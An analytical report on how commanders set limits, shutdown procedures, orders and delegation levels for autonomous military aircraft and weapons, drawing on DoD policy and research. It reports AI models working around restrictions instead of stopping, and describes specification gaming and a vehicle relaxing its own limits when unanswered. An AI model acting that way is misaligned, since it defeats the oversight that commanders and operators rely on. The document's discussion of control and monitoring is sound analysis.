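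The pilot in those tests was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which run-time assurance kept an X-62A flown by a neural network from colliding. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for flight tests of a neural-network wingman, assumed that there was no adversary and that a safety pilot was ready to take over. An uncrewed aircraft in a war would have no safety pilot, and an enemy would make run-time assurance harder.

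### Target classes and weapons control status

The rules of engagement and the day's order can restrict which classes of target an aircraft may attack within its assigned area, such as tanks and missile launchers. The aircraft's classifier applies this restriction by labeling objects, and the weapon stays locked if the label is anything other than a permitted class. The restriction fails if the classifier mislabels the object.

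A weapon limited to a class of targets still has a good deal of freedom. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, distinguishes a class from a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon that engages only the formation an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, while one that looks for any tank of a certain model is autonomous because it selects the targets itself.

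Air-defence forces also use a weapons control status, which a commander can change by radio as the situation develops. Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. A unit that misses the message keeps following the old status, which is most dangerous when the commander has just changed it from free to hold.

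An AI system that cannot identify an approaching aircraft holds its fire under weapons tight but may shoot under weapons free. Changing the status can therefore make a cautious system dangerous without any change to its software. Before declaring weapons free, a commander needs to know how often the system fails to recognise friendly and civilian aircraft. A low rate of mistaking them for enemies would be reassuring under tight, but it is not enough under free.

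Weapons hold is the easiest status to enforce, because a switch that cuts the firing circuit does not have to identify anything. But according to U.S. Air Force doctrine, the right of self-defence is inherent in all weapon control procedures, though it may or may not extend to defending others. Someone therefore has to decide in advance whether an uncrewed aircraft may fire to defend itself. If it may, a simple switch is no longer enough, because software has to judge what counts as an attack.

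### Aegis doctrine statements

The US Navy has long let commanders set conditions for automatic fire. Its Aegis combat system, which went to sea in 1983, detects and tracks threats to a ship and directs weapons against them. The Naval Sea Systems Command describes the result as "almost instantaneous decisions to engage". Speed matters because a missile that comes over the horizon 25 km away at 300 metres a second arrives in 83 seconds.

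The ship's commander therefore makes some of the decisions beforehand in doctrine statements, which are settings in the combat system rather than published principles. Each statement pairs a set of conditions with a response, which can range from an alert to automatic fire. The conditions can include an object's speed, height, distance and course, and whether it has identified itself electronically. An invented example is "If an unidentified object approaches within 20 km, below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second, engage it." A Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, provides for crews to enter doctrine by hand to select and adjust automated reactions.

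The crew can prepare several statements and activate the ones that suit the situation. The commander might allow only alerts near a busy airport, but automatic fire in open water during a war. A statement takes effect when an object meets all its conditions. It fails if a harmless aircraft meets them, if an enemy missile flies in a way nobody anticipated, or if the crew forgets to deactivate it when the ship moves on.

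This is a useful precedent because officers can read a statement and work out what would trigger it. They may not know what will appear on the radar, but they know how the system will respond to a given speed and height. Nobody can write out a comparable list of the images that a neural network will label as tanks. Readable rules do not ensure good results, though. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

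### Lost links and shutdown

Developers write the procedure an aircraft follows when it loses its radio link. Before take-off, the staff choose settings such as where the aircraft goes and how long it waits for a valid message before starting the procedure. The hard decision is whether an armed aircraft should still be allowed to attack after it loses the link. Locking the weapons at once would let an enemy disarm the whole fleet with a jammer, but leaving them active would mean nobody could call off an attack if refugees entered the area.

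One compromise is to make permission to attack expire. An aircraft might be allowed to attack for ten minutes after the last valid message and then have to lock its weapons. The commander can shorten this period where civilians are likely to appear and lengthen it over open sea. Return routes also need planning, because if all 20 aircraft use the same one, the enemy will soon learn where to wait.

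The directive lists degraded communications, jamming and false signals among the causes of weapon failure, but it has no specific rule for a lost link. It does require that trained operators have clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions, and that the department be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour.

An operator can order a shutdown after seeing something wrong, or a monitor can start one automatically. Designers first have to decide what a shutdown should do, because a ground robot can brake and stand still, but an aircraft whose engine stops will fall on whatever is below. For an aircraft, it makes sense to have separate commands for locking the weapons, returning to base and ending the flight. Shutdown can fail because the signal does not arrive or arrives too late, or because an enemy learns to send it. It is also a poor safeguard if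 the AI has to carry out the command itself, so a relay that cuts the firing circuit directly is much better.

### The rule to stop or ask

The directive combines several of these layers in one requirement. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

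If one of the armed aircraft is following a missile launcher that drives out of the box, for instance, it must break off or request permission to continue. If the link is down, it must break off. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, including the unarmed version of this aircraft.

Senior officials check a new autonomous weapon's design against this rule before formal development, unless the weapon is in an exempt category. They review the weapon again before fielding, using a checklist that covers testing, training and deactivation but does not repeat the rule. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in urgent cases, but the rule would still apply because it is also part of the directive's general policy. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026,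 so the rule could change soon.

An air-defence system that stops firing in the middle of an attack leaves the crew exposed. The directive allows for this by calling for an acceptable level of unintended engagements while the force still achieves its mission, and it expressly rejects minimising risk by never engaging.

The more serious difficulty is that a weapon can stop or consult an operator only if it detects a problem. With a clock and a position sensor, it can detect that an engagement will exceed its time limit or leave the permitted area. But if the classifier labels a tractor as a missile launcher, the software registers no breach and the attack continues. Engineers can make the weapon consult an operator whenever the classifier's confidence falls below, say, 95 per cent. That will catch some errors, but neural networks can also assign high confidence to wrong answers.

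### Limits that depend on perception

Run-time assurance works well for flight because the monitor's task is much easier than the pilot's. A program can keep a jet above 18,700 feet without being able to dogfight. A rule such as "attack only tanks" is harder to enforce because the monitor would need its own classifier to recognize tanks.

In X-62A tests that ended in April 2026, AI agents used live infrared data to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the AI locked on to the target itself, which human operators had done in the earlier dogfights. Safety trips can keep the X-62A from breaking up or hitting the ground, but they cannot detect that it is chasing the wrong jet. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the school tested stronger safety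 rules in the same month, but these concern operational limits that users set.

Engineers and commanders can still set limits that do not depend on the classifier. Radar can measure an object's length and speed, much as Aegis does with aircraft, and rule out a van that the classifier has mislabeled as a tank. A monitor can block attacks near any mapped building. The commander can also restrict firing to places that civilians have left, so the classifier has few civilian vehicles to mislabel.

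The number of weapons is also a limit. If each aircraft carries two missiles, the whole fleet can make at most 40 wrong attacks before someone reloads it. That is a terrible number, but it is a hard bound, and a commander can reduce it to four by giving live missiles to only two of the aircraft. These measures reduce how often the classifier's mistakes lead to an attack and how much harm they can do, but they don't make the classifier more accurate.

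### Limits given as instructions

Some strategists would build more of the limits into the AI. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that a human who approves only the final strike intervenes too late, because algorithms have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. They want developers to encode the commander's intent and the rules of engagement as constraints and weights that influence every decision leading to a strike.

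Early decisions can indeed leave the human with poor choices, and a geofence does nothing about that. But the article is a proposal without test results, and a weight inside the system can fail along with the rest of it. Encoded intent might well improve the choices an AI makes within its limits, but a force would still want a separate monitor for those limits.

Written instructions to AI agents are even weaker. If a staff officer tells a language model not to contact other units, the model processes that instruction along with the rest of its input, and no separate mechanism makes it comply. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping.

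A headquarters can enforce many of these limits outside the model. It can run a planning agent on an isolated network, with an account that can read supply tables and save drafts but cannot send orders. If the administrators have set the permissions correctly, the agent has no direct means of sending an order, no matter how the model interprets its instructions. The permissions do not prevent a wrong grid reference in a draft, so the officer who sends the order still has to check it.

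## How a commander's intent is turned into orders for a machine

A boundary monitor can keep the 20 search aircraft inside their area, but it doesn't set their search priorities. The commander has to do that, either with a detailed order that lists routes, heights and times or with a mission order that states the goal and leaves the routes to the subordinate. Some officers and researchers now want to give mission orders to machines as well as people.

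### Mission command, principle by principle

The US Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), by the security researcher Robert Bunker, compares each with what armed robots can do. Bunker holds that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" command and control. AUSA, the Army association that published the paper, quotes Bunker's remark that no military theorist ever imagined armed robots. That explains why the doctrine assumes people, but it does not settle whether the doctrine could be extended to robots.

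Viher (2020), who reviewed the paper for a Croatian military journal, sets out its reasoning. Competence and risk acceptance suit machines because software can calculate them and neither depends on emotion. A machine can share understanding only in a logical sense, because it cannot grasp the moral side of a situation. Intent, orders and initiative work for problems with a clear mathematical definition, but work less well as the battlefield becomes more complex. Mutual trust does not work at all, because people build it over time from shared experience.

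Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, reached a more favorable conclusion the same month in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Michael uses the principles to decide how much freedom a weapon should get. A weapon that operates far from human oversight, where people can do little to intervene once it is in use, needs much more testing and training than one that works beside a person. The commander then decides how much initiative to give the weapon, based on how much risk is acceptable, and states this in the intent and orders.

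Michael also expects the risks to change. An uncrewed weapon endangers fewer of the commander's own troops, so escalation and harm to civilians become the main concerns. The unarmed search aircraft may be suited to bolder orders because nobody is aboard, but on Michael's argument the armed version could deserve a tighter order than a human crew would get.

Hepworth and colleagues started from Bunker's verdicts and revised four of them.

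| Principle | Bunker: does it apply to machines? | Hepworth and colleagues: does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as confidence in how the machine functions |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

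Hepworth and colleagues' case for mission orders is their most persuasive. Such an order gives a goal and some constraints without dictating the method, which is how engineers pose a problem to planning software. Their case for shared understanding is weaker. They say that a machine can hold a working model of the mission, but concede that researchers have not measured or even defined what a machine understands. All four revisions rest on a story about a fictional vehicle, which shows that the vocabulary of mission command can describe such a machine but does not show that anyone has built one.

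Bunker's verdicts are also dated, because they came before armed forces had language models that could act on loosely worded instructions. The worry about complexity still applies, however. A model may restate an intent perfectly and still act on it differently from one run to the next, as models did when researchers gave them the same crisis five times.

### Meaningful human command

Diplomats and campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control" of weapons. Hepworth and colleagues define it as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Most definitions require trained, well-informed operators with the means and time to intervene, a reliable and predictable design, and a way to hold people accountable. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

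Hepworth and colleagues propose meaningful human command as an alternative to control. Under it, a machine acts on its own within a commander's intent and within limits that testers have certified. The commander decides what to achieve and why, and the machine works out how. If one of the search aircraft turned aside to look at a barn, an operator exercising control would see the turn and could cancel it, while a commander exercising command would hear about it only if it crossed a reporting threshold. Hepworth and colleagues argue that control like the operator's needs a continuous link, which an enemy can attack, and gives up the speed that made the machine attractive.

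Their story contains a complete spoken order. A soldier lies unconscious and needs surgery, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. An uncrewed ground vehicle offers three routes, with estimates of journey time, detection, energy use and breakdown for each. The commander picks a partly covered track and says, "Prioritise concealment over speed". The vehicle must report at once if its exposure rises above normal limits, and must notify the commander with a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. It repeats the mission back and sets off.

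The track turns out to be dusty, so the vehicle slows down, loses 2 to 3 per cent, and only reports the change. Then a fallen tree forces a detour, with a loss of 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message has failed, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as disciplined initiative, and for that casualty it was probably the right choice. But the order only required the vehicle to notify the commander. It did not specify whether the vehicle should wait for an answer, or what it should do if the message never arrived, so the vehicle relaxed its own limits. An armed aircraft that did the same would violate the American rule that a weapon must stop or ask when it cannot finish within its constraints. An enemy could also use a jammer to make the vehicle relax its limits at will. Every order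 that requires a machine to ask its commander therefore also needs to specify what the machine should do if it gets no answer.

A commander who adopted this model would write only a few sentences, giving the purpose, the priorities in order, and some numerical thresholds for reporting. Whoever makes those sentences usable by a machine would do most of the work. Hepworth and colleagues point to JSwarm, a language for directing swarms with a structure borrowed from the Aboriginal Australian language Jingulu, and to Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary for representing decisions, roles and constraints.

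### Advance control directives

In an earlier chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, the Australian researcher S. Kate Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders do most of their thinking before the mission. Devitt bases the proposed advance control directive on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The control directive would govern a machine when people cannot usefully intervene because it acts too fast for them to follow, it acts so slowly that their attention drifts, or there are too many machines to watch. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and software that counters cyberattacks.

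To write orders for a machine, a commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down a simulated cyber defence enough to examine each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol enough to hold their attention. The team would choose the machine's responses and the conditions that trigger them, check that the machine carried them out properly, and adjust them.

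Devitt lists nine kinds of content for the finished document:

- a general description of the machine and its vulnerabilities
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the missions and parameters that the directive authorises
- governance rules and legal obligations
- the commander's goals, risk preferences and values
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures
- plans for recovering a damaged machine
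- the records it must keep

Only the entry on goals, preferences and values resembles a commander's intent. The rest is more like a contract, and Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with many more options and decision paths. These orders also have to cover inaction. If an uncrewed vessel on a secret patrol comes across a stranded boat, somebody must have decided beforehand whether it should help, which would give away its position.

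Ten yes-or-no conditions of this kind produce 1,024 combinations, and 20 produce more than a million. Planners can treat many of these alike, but they cannot rehearse them all, so the directive needs a safe default for whatever it leaves out. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that care directives, the medical precedent, fail to change the outcomes that matter, because real illnesses rarely follow the scenarios that patients discussed. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement. This is convincing for a limit on area or time, but less so when a neural network has to classify the boat as stranded or not.

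### Synthesized command and control

Elise Annett and James Giordano propose encoding a commander's intent in the software, which they call "synthesized" command and control. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they wanted immediate human evaluation and approval whenever a system designated or engaged a target, partly because AI could not yet interpret intent accurately. By May 2026 their position had changed, and in Breaking Defense they called the usual reliance on human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". They do not explain in the later article whether AI has become better at interpreting intent.

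They describe the method in terms of a frequency spectrum. An agent's behaviour, A(f), is a mixture of components that change at different frequencies f. Slow components carry lasting things such as the commander's intent and policy, and fast ones are reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component. If the weighting is a simple multiplication, the resulting behaviour is:

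S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

For the search aircraft, covering the area by evening would be a slow component and turning aside for the barn a fast one. A commander might allow more fast reactions over open farmland and fewer near a border. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to assign a frequency to a decision. If an aircraft consistently mistook tractors for launchers all day, the error would presumably count as slow, and the filter might let it through.

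Under this scheme the commander would state priorities, acceptable risks and conditions, and somebody would turn them into numbers. A wish can be written as a weight, which the planner balances against other goals, or as a constraint, which every route must satisfy. Suppose the planner gives a route one point for each per cent of the area it covers, and subtracts five points for flying over a village. It will fly over the village whenever doing so adds more than five percentage points of coverage. Raising the penalty to 50 makes this rare, but a large enough gain in coverage would still outweigh it. A constraint would rule out every route over the village, whatever the gain. The commander has to decide which wishes can be traded against others, which people usually do by judgment, without writing down a figure.

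### Translating plain language

The Pentagon hopes to let commanders instruct machines in words instead of figures. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The software came out of a prize competition, worth up to $100 million, that opened in January 2026. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the sponsoring groups at the time, wanted commanders to direct machines "through plain language" by stating the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. The department plans to publish results when the competition ends.

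Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine a similar exchange. The soldier states an objective, its wider purpose, and any limits and preferences. The machine returns an estimate of whether the available means fit the task and how likely the mission is to succeed. They add that the soldier and the algorithm must share reference points. Officers get theirs from map exercises, historical cases and war games, so the Army would have to record much of that experience as data.

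Some of those involved want to use language models only to translate commands. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), OpenAI's model would turn spoken commands into digital instructions but would not operate the swarm or choose targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials also want generative AI to translate commands but not control the drones' behaviour.

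That restriction is sensible, but a model that only translates orders still shapes the mission. If a commander says "keep clear of the village", the model has to pick a distance, and 100 metres and 1 kilometre are both reasonable readings. Whichever it picks goes to all 20 aircraft. The commander can catch a bad choice by having the system read the order back and draw it on a map before take-off. The system should produce that read-back from the settings it is about to send, because one that only rephrases the commander's sentence will sound right even when the settings are wrong.

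### A specimen order

The order below is for one afternoon's flight by the 20 unarmed aircraft. The east road runs straight across the 10 km by 10 km box.

| Part | Wording | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find enemy vehicles that could attack our supply convoy on the east road tonight. Do not let the enemy learn which road it will use. If the two conflict, put secrecy first. | Nothing directly |
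| End state | By 18:00, we have photographs taken since 16:00 of all ground within 1 km of the road. | All of it, from position and camera records |
| End state | We know where the enemy vehicles near the road are. | The vehicles found, but not the ones missed |
| Freedoms | Choose the routes, the search pattern and how the aircraft divide the work. If the link fails, keep searching and bring the photographs back by 18:00. | Only the return time |
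| Prohibitions | Do not leave the box, fly below 150 metres, or fly before 14:00 or after 18:00. | All of it |
| Prohibitions | Do not search in a way that shows the road is important. | Only a numerical substitute |
| Ask a human | Ask if fewer than 12 aircraft are still flying. If nobody answers within five minutes, continue with those left. | All of it |
| Ask a human | Ask before following vehicles that seem to be carrying civilians. If nobody answers within five minutes, leave them alone. | The five minutes, while spotting civilians depends on the classifier |
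| Stop | Return if two independent position sources disagree by more than 50 metres, or if we send the recall signal. | All of it |
| Stop | Return if snow covers the ground. | Only as well as the camera software recognises snow |
| Stop | Return if we have found three false reports in the last 50 sorties. | The count, once people have checked the reports |

The staff can load the lines on area, height and time into the separate monitor that enforces such limits. The line on false reports depends on people finding out what was on the ground, though it looks just as firm. If the staff falls behind on this checking, the aircraft will keep flying after they should have stopped.

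Secrecy is much harder to check. Aircraft that photographed only the strip along the road would meet the first end state but show the enemy exactly where to wait. A staff officer could write a substitute, such as "spend no more than 30 per cent of flying time within 1 km of the road". Although this limit seems modest for a strip that makes up 20 per cent of the box, all 20 aircraft could obey it and still spend the last 72 minutes of a four-hour flight over the road together. The officer could add that no more than six aircraft may be over the strip at once, but the planner might then produce some other revealing pattern. Each substitute prevents one way of defeating the purpose, and the officer has to think of the next one unaided.

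Some instructions need not appear in the day's order. HCSS (2021), a Dutch security think tank, recommends building core rules of engagement and the principles of humanitarian law into a system's design, with an open architecture so that rules can be added for each mission. An order for the armed version would add at least the permitted classes of target, a smaller area in which the aircraft may fire, and an instruction not to attack if a request for permission goes unanswered.

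### Detailed orders or mission orders

The first objection is that a machine might follow the wording of an order but miss its purpose, which AI researchers call specification gaming. An aircraft told to search a roadside for trucks could photograph every metre of it from so high up that a truck is three pixels wide. Planning software told to "put secrecy first" could keep the aircraft away from the road altogether, because that is the surest way to stay hidden. A lieutenant would know from years of shared training that the commander meant secrecy to decide only close calls, but the software has only the information people gave it.

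Watching the machine's behaviour may not expose the gap. Hepworth and colleagues, who favour mission orders for machines, give the example of a supply vehicle that always stays near the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might well think it has grown attached to the sergeant, when in fact a quirk in its training has biased it towards familiar data. The behaviour causes no problem until the sergeant goes somewhere the supplies should not be.

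On this view, only people should receive mission orders. A squadron officer would turn the commander's intent into detailed instructions for the aircraft, so that a person does all the interpreting. Michael partly supports this, observing that humans are more likely to grasp guidance that is not "easily programmable". A human working closely with a weapon can apply the commander's intent without anyone programming it, but a weapon with less human supervision needs the intent, the rules and the law in its software, along with the means to apply them.

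Advocates of command by intent reply that detailed control needs constant communications, which an enemy will jam. Constant transmission also reveals a headquarters' location. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) traces command by intent to a time when armies had outgrown their communications, and reformers such as Helmuth von Moltke needed units that could act without fresh instructions. Detailed plans have also failed, and Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

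*Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) makes the most sweeping argument for delegation, based on speed. Lacey expects that once AI can match people at every cognitive task, it will run the decisive opening battles entirely, and any force that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. American forces have already used AI-supported targeting to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days, or over 340 a day. Nobody could write a long order for each of those strikes. But speed doesn't affect whether a machine will interpret an intent correctly, and a misinterpretation does more damage when the machine acts on it quickly.

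Jamming is a much stronger objection to steering aircraft by radio than to giving them detailed orders, because a machine can follow detailed orders without a link. A cruise missile does this, and an advance control directive works on the same principle. Jamming can still cause harm under mission orders. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* notes that it also hampers coordination among the drones, so 20 aircraft that share an intent may still search the same field twice.

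The two sides disagree most over what a machine should do when its order does not fit the situation and nobody can answer. It can give up or improvise. In the unarmed search, improvising might lose a few aircraft and waste an afternoon, so a mission order is reasonable for everything except the fixed limits. An armed aircraft that improvises may attack a tractor driver. The commander can write that part of the order in detail and make "do not attack" the default, but an enemy could then protect its launchers with a jammer. Many commanders would accept that drawback over farmland. On a ship with a missile 80 seconds away, holding fire may kill the crew, so the captain has good reason to make firing the default.

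## How authority is delegated through the chain of command

A captain who makes firing the default is using authority delegated by superiors. On an American ship, that authority comes from the president through the secretary of defense and the commander responsible for the region, and each of them can attach conditions to it or withdraw it. The White House memorandum on national security AI defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals". Under that definition, an AI system cannot be part of the chain, so a person in the chain has to decide how much the system may do before a human approves.

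### Four levels of delegation

| Level | What the machine does | If nobody answers | Harm it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Proposes and waits | It does nothing | Large and permanent | Attacking a vehicle |
| Supervision with a veto | Acts while a person watches and can stop it | It carries on | Large, but waiting would be worse | Shooting down missiles aimed at a ship |
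| Command by negation | Announces an action and carries it out unless a superior forbids it | It goes ahead | Moderate, and reversible at some cost | Moving six aircraft to another part of the search area |
| Full delegation | Acts within its bounds and reports afterwards | Nobody was asked | Small or easily undone | Choosing a route |

Command by negation comes from the US Navy, which uses it among human officers. The admiral of a carrier group puts one officer in charge of air defence and another in charge of hunting submarines. The officers tell the admiral what they are doing and keep going unless the admiral overrules them. This saves the time they would spend waiting for an answer, but it relies on the admiral hearing what they report. If communications are jammed, an aircraft that needs approval for each action can't act, while an aircraft under command by negation can keep acting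 without its superior being able to overrule it.

Overload has a similar effect. Suppose each of the 20 search aircraft raises three questions an hour, and one officer needs a minute to consider each question, so the officer is fully occupied. If the fleet doubles, 60 questions an hour go unread. When every action needs approval, the actions behind those 60 questions don't happen, and the squadron soon complains. Under command by negation they all go ahead, possibly without anyone noticing that the officer now checks only half of the fleet's questions.

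A rough calculation helps to match the level to the harm. Suppose 1 in 20 detours wastes ten minutes, and the officer would catch 80 per cent of the bad ones. Checking a detour takes a minute and saves an average of 0.4 minutes of flying (0.05 × 0.8 × 10), so the officer should leave detours to the aircraft. For the armed version, suppose 1 in 100 of the vehicles it picks is civilian. The same officer would prevent one wrong attack in every 125 requests, and the checks would add about two hours of waiting in total. Most commanders would accept that delay over farmland. On a ship with a missile 80 seconds away, a single check would take most of the remaining time.

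Whether an action can be reversed depends on its timing as well as its type. A staff agent's supply order is easy to cancel before the trucks leave and much harder to cancel afterwards, so a headquarters might fully delegate drafting the order but require approval to send it. An unarmed aircraft that strays over a border can turn back, but the neighbouring government will already have seen it. One aircraft may therefore need several levels of delegation at once, with full delegation for its route, negation for a change of search area, and approval for anything near the border.

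*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the requirement, and some time-critical defence would be exempt. The burden would be small. Even at the pace of the American campaign in Iran, about 340 strikes a day, the pauses would total about 28 minutes a day. But five seconds is rarely long enough to find out who is in a truck, so a person could approve a strike without knowing whom it would hit.

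The order that grants permission should also set out how that permission ends. A superior can revoke it by radio if the link works, while a time limit needs no link. It also makes sense to let more people withdraw permission than grant it. Any officer who sees refugees enter the area could move the armed aircraft from supervision back to approval of each attack, but only the commander who first allowed supervision could restore it, because tightening control needlessly over farmland wastes an afternoon, while loosening it needlessly may kill someone. On a ship under attack, tightening control needlessly is the more dangerous mistake, so the captain would want to keep the decisions both to grant and to withdraw permission.

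### Who approves an autonomous weapon in the United States

Before an American commander can choose a level, senior defense officials usually have to approve the weapon. Under the DoD directive on autonomy in weapons, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, the three officials review the finished weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. By then the weapon must have a monitoring plan, a completed legal review and a demonstrated ability to be reprogrammed quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

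Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by firing at equipment in a sudden or massed attack
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by firing at equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

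The armed search aircraft would need the full review because they look for any missile launcher and choose the individual targets themselves. An automatic gun that protects a ship from missiles would be exempt, as would a supervised interceptor that escorts the unarmed aircraft and shoots down enemy drones. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, but the three senior officials do not have to examine them.

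The exemptions depend on intended use, so they also limit commanders. A regional commander who has a supervised gun for defending a base can't use it to hunt boats without new approval from Washington. Makers who substantially change an approved weapon also need a new review. Commanders may keep more human control over a weapon than its design requires, and some do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Changing a software setting may be enough to move a weapon like that into another legal category. If its makers intend the autonomous setting to be used, the weapon needs the senior review. If they don't, they would do well to remove the setting so that a unit under pressure can't turn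 it on.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* points out that this does not mean a human in the loop. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The flexibility is defensible, since no single level suits both a missile defence gun and an aircraft over a village. But it also lets the officials who apply the phrase largely decide, in private, what it requires. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have come up for review.

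Congress now requires notice when the deputy secretary waives the senior review in an urgent case. The requirement is in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The department is also pressing approvers to move faster. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and approvers are to issue interim permission when tests point to low or manageable risk. If an approver has not answered within 30 days, the request is still not approved, but the requester must tell the secretary's front office. This pressure seems reasonable for a jammer that three other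 bases already use, but it would be more worrying for a weapon whose failure rate nobody has measured, because approvers can most easily avoid writing an explanation by agreeing.

Few people are available to advise on such choices. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and that congressional auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. For four of the ten AI projects the auditors surveyed, officials said the requirements did not match the department's responsible AI principles.

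### The directive and the targeting doctrine in 2026

President Trump signed the White House memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026. It gave the secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest that outsiders can read. The department must tell Congress when it changes the directive, but part of the new policy may stay secret because the memorandum has a classified annex.

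The memorandum also settles, as far as the president can, who may withdraw an AI system from use. No company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule followed a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon uses on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons, saying that current models are not reliable enough. The government's position makes military sense, because a supplier that can switch off a weapon during a battle has some command over it. But the supplier may know more than anyone in the chain of command about how its model fails. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude or any other leading model inside an autonomous weapon.

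The Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which describes how the services choose what to attack, in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg's account, published in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes current practice as a human in the loop initiating actions. A new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, whatever tools they use.

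Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official and the chapter could both be right, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. How much control the human has depends on which decisions count as critical. If approving a list of 1,000 targets is critical but choosing the order of attack is not, a human could be in the loop for one decision a day while software made all the others. The official's assurance also covers only current practice, which the directive would allow the department to change without a new law.

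The doctrine guides commanders, as does Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, the US Air Force's April 2025 note on AI. A commander can draw on either when deciding how much to delegate, but neither authorises anything by itself. The commander still needs an approved weapon and rules of engagement that allow its use.

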